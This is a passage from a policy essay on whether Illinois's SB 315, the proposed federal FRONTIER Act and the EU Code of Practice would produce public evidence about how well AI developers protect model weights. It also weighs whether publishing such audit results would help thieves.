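Governments could require some of this evidence, and Illinois has gone furthest. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from January 2028, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 calculations.

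The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, so the audit should cover theft and tampering. The auditor must explain each departure from the Act and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary within 30 days. From 2028 or 2029, outsiders should therefore be able to read whether a developer secures its weights as it claims to. Comparing one year's report with the next may also show whether the developer acted on the recommendations.

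The Act is less useful for judging how good the defences are, because the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic met its May 2025 standard without asking whether one of the sophisticated insiders excluded from that standard could steal Claude. The developer also chooses the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform. Levi and colleagues list no requirement for planted tests, surprise visits or a record of how long repairs took, although some auditors might include them as good practice.

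Illinois will also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a missing audit counts as a violation. The state will publish its first annual report on incidents by January 2029, according to *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

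The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would produce more evidence. It would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any theft or modification of them, within 72 hours. California's existing Act counts these events as incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury, which would exclude nearly every theft.

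Under the bill, large developers would need an annual audit by a third party with full access to the relevant records, staff and systems. The company could pay the auditor but could not make payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The very largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation with a government licence. It would report at least every six months, and several of the rules for it answer the signs of mere appearance:

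- The organisation sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
- The report has to describe any material limits on scope, access or information.
- The organisation lists the corrective actions it recommends, which would let the government see how many the developer had carried out six months later.
- It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

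The last rule gives verifiers a selfish reason to report bad news. It could also encourage them to write long lists of minor warnings that nobody reads, since a verifier who has warned about everything is hard to blame.

The bill would still leave a gap, because it would have the government report incidents to Congress in anonymous, aggregated form. Readers could learn that there had been four thefts of weights in a year, but not whether the victims had embedded evaluators. Only officials with the original reports could compare incidents at developers with and without embedded evaluators, and they would still have few incidents to compare.

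The bill's future is uncertain. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reported the same month in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. At the start of December, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting the bill. She might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets in January, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

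The rewriting matters for Illinois because the July version could have ended the state's audits before the first one took place. That version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in third-party auditing and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the laws it targeted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on 19 November would instead let stricter state laws survive, though she had not released the full text. Someone would then have to decide which laws count as stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. An Illinois audit with weaker rules on conflicts of interest but higher repeat penalties would be hard to classify.

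California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill was designed to produce figures on how well developers protect their weights. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still described Illinois as the only state that requires independent audits of frontier developers.

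Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is already in use. Signatories promise to protect their weights, including from insiders, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. The AI Office could therefore build up a valuable record of these breaches, but the public gets at most summaries. Outsiders will have to rely on the AI Office to tell them if the record shows anything about evaluators.

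### Whether publication helps attackers

Developers can object that all this evidence would help thieves, at least until someone fixes the flaws. Even a success rate alone has some value to thieves. If one developer stopped 90% of mock thefts and another stopped 30%, they would know that the second was the easier target.

The objection is a good reason to control details and timing. A developer can publish the share of planted flaws that people caught, the share of serious flaws closed within 30 days, and the number of surprise checks without describing any route into its systems. It can also delay publication until someone has retested the repairs. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions for cybersecurity but require the developer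 to describe and justify them and to send the government an unredacted copy.

A company could announce how many tests it will run in the coming year and when it will report on them, so that readers would notice if it published only its good results. If comparisons between developers seem too dangerous, a regulator could publish figures for the whole industry and keep individual scores confidential. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells Congress every year how many mock attacks guards at nuclear plants failed to stop, and the plants have continued to operate.

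The objection that disclosure could help thieves is much weaker when a company uses it to hide what an evaluator did not examine. A company can disclose that the evaluators did not review weight storage without helping a thief get into it, and readers would then know not to treat the evaluators' report as evidence that the storage is secure.
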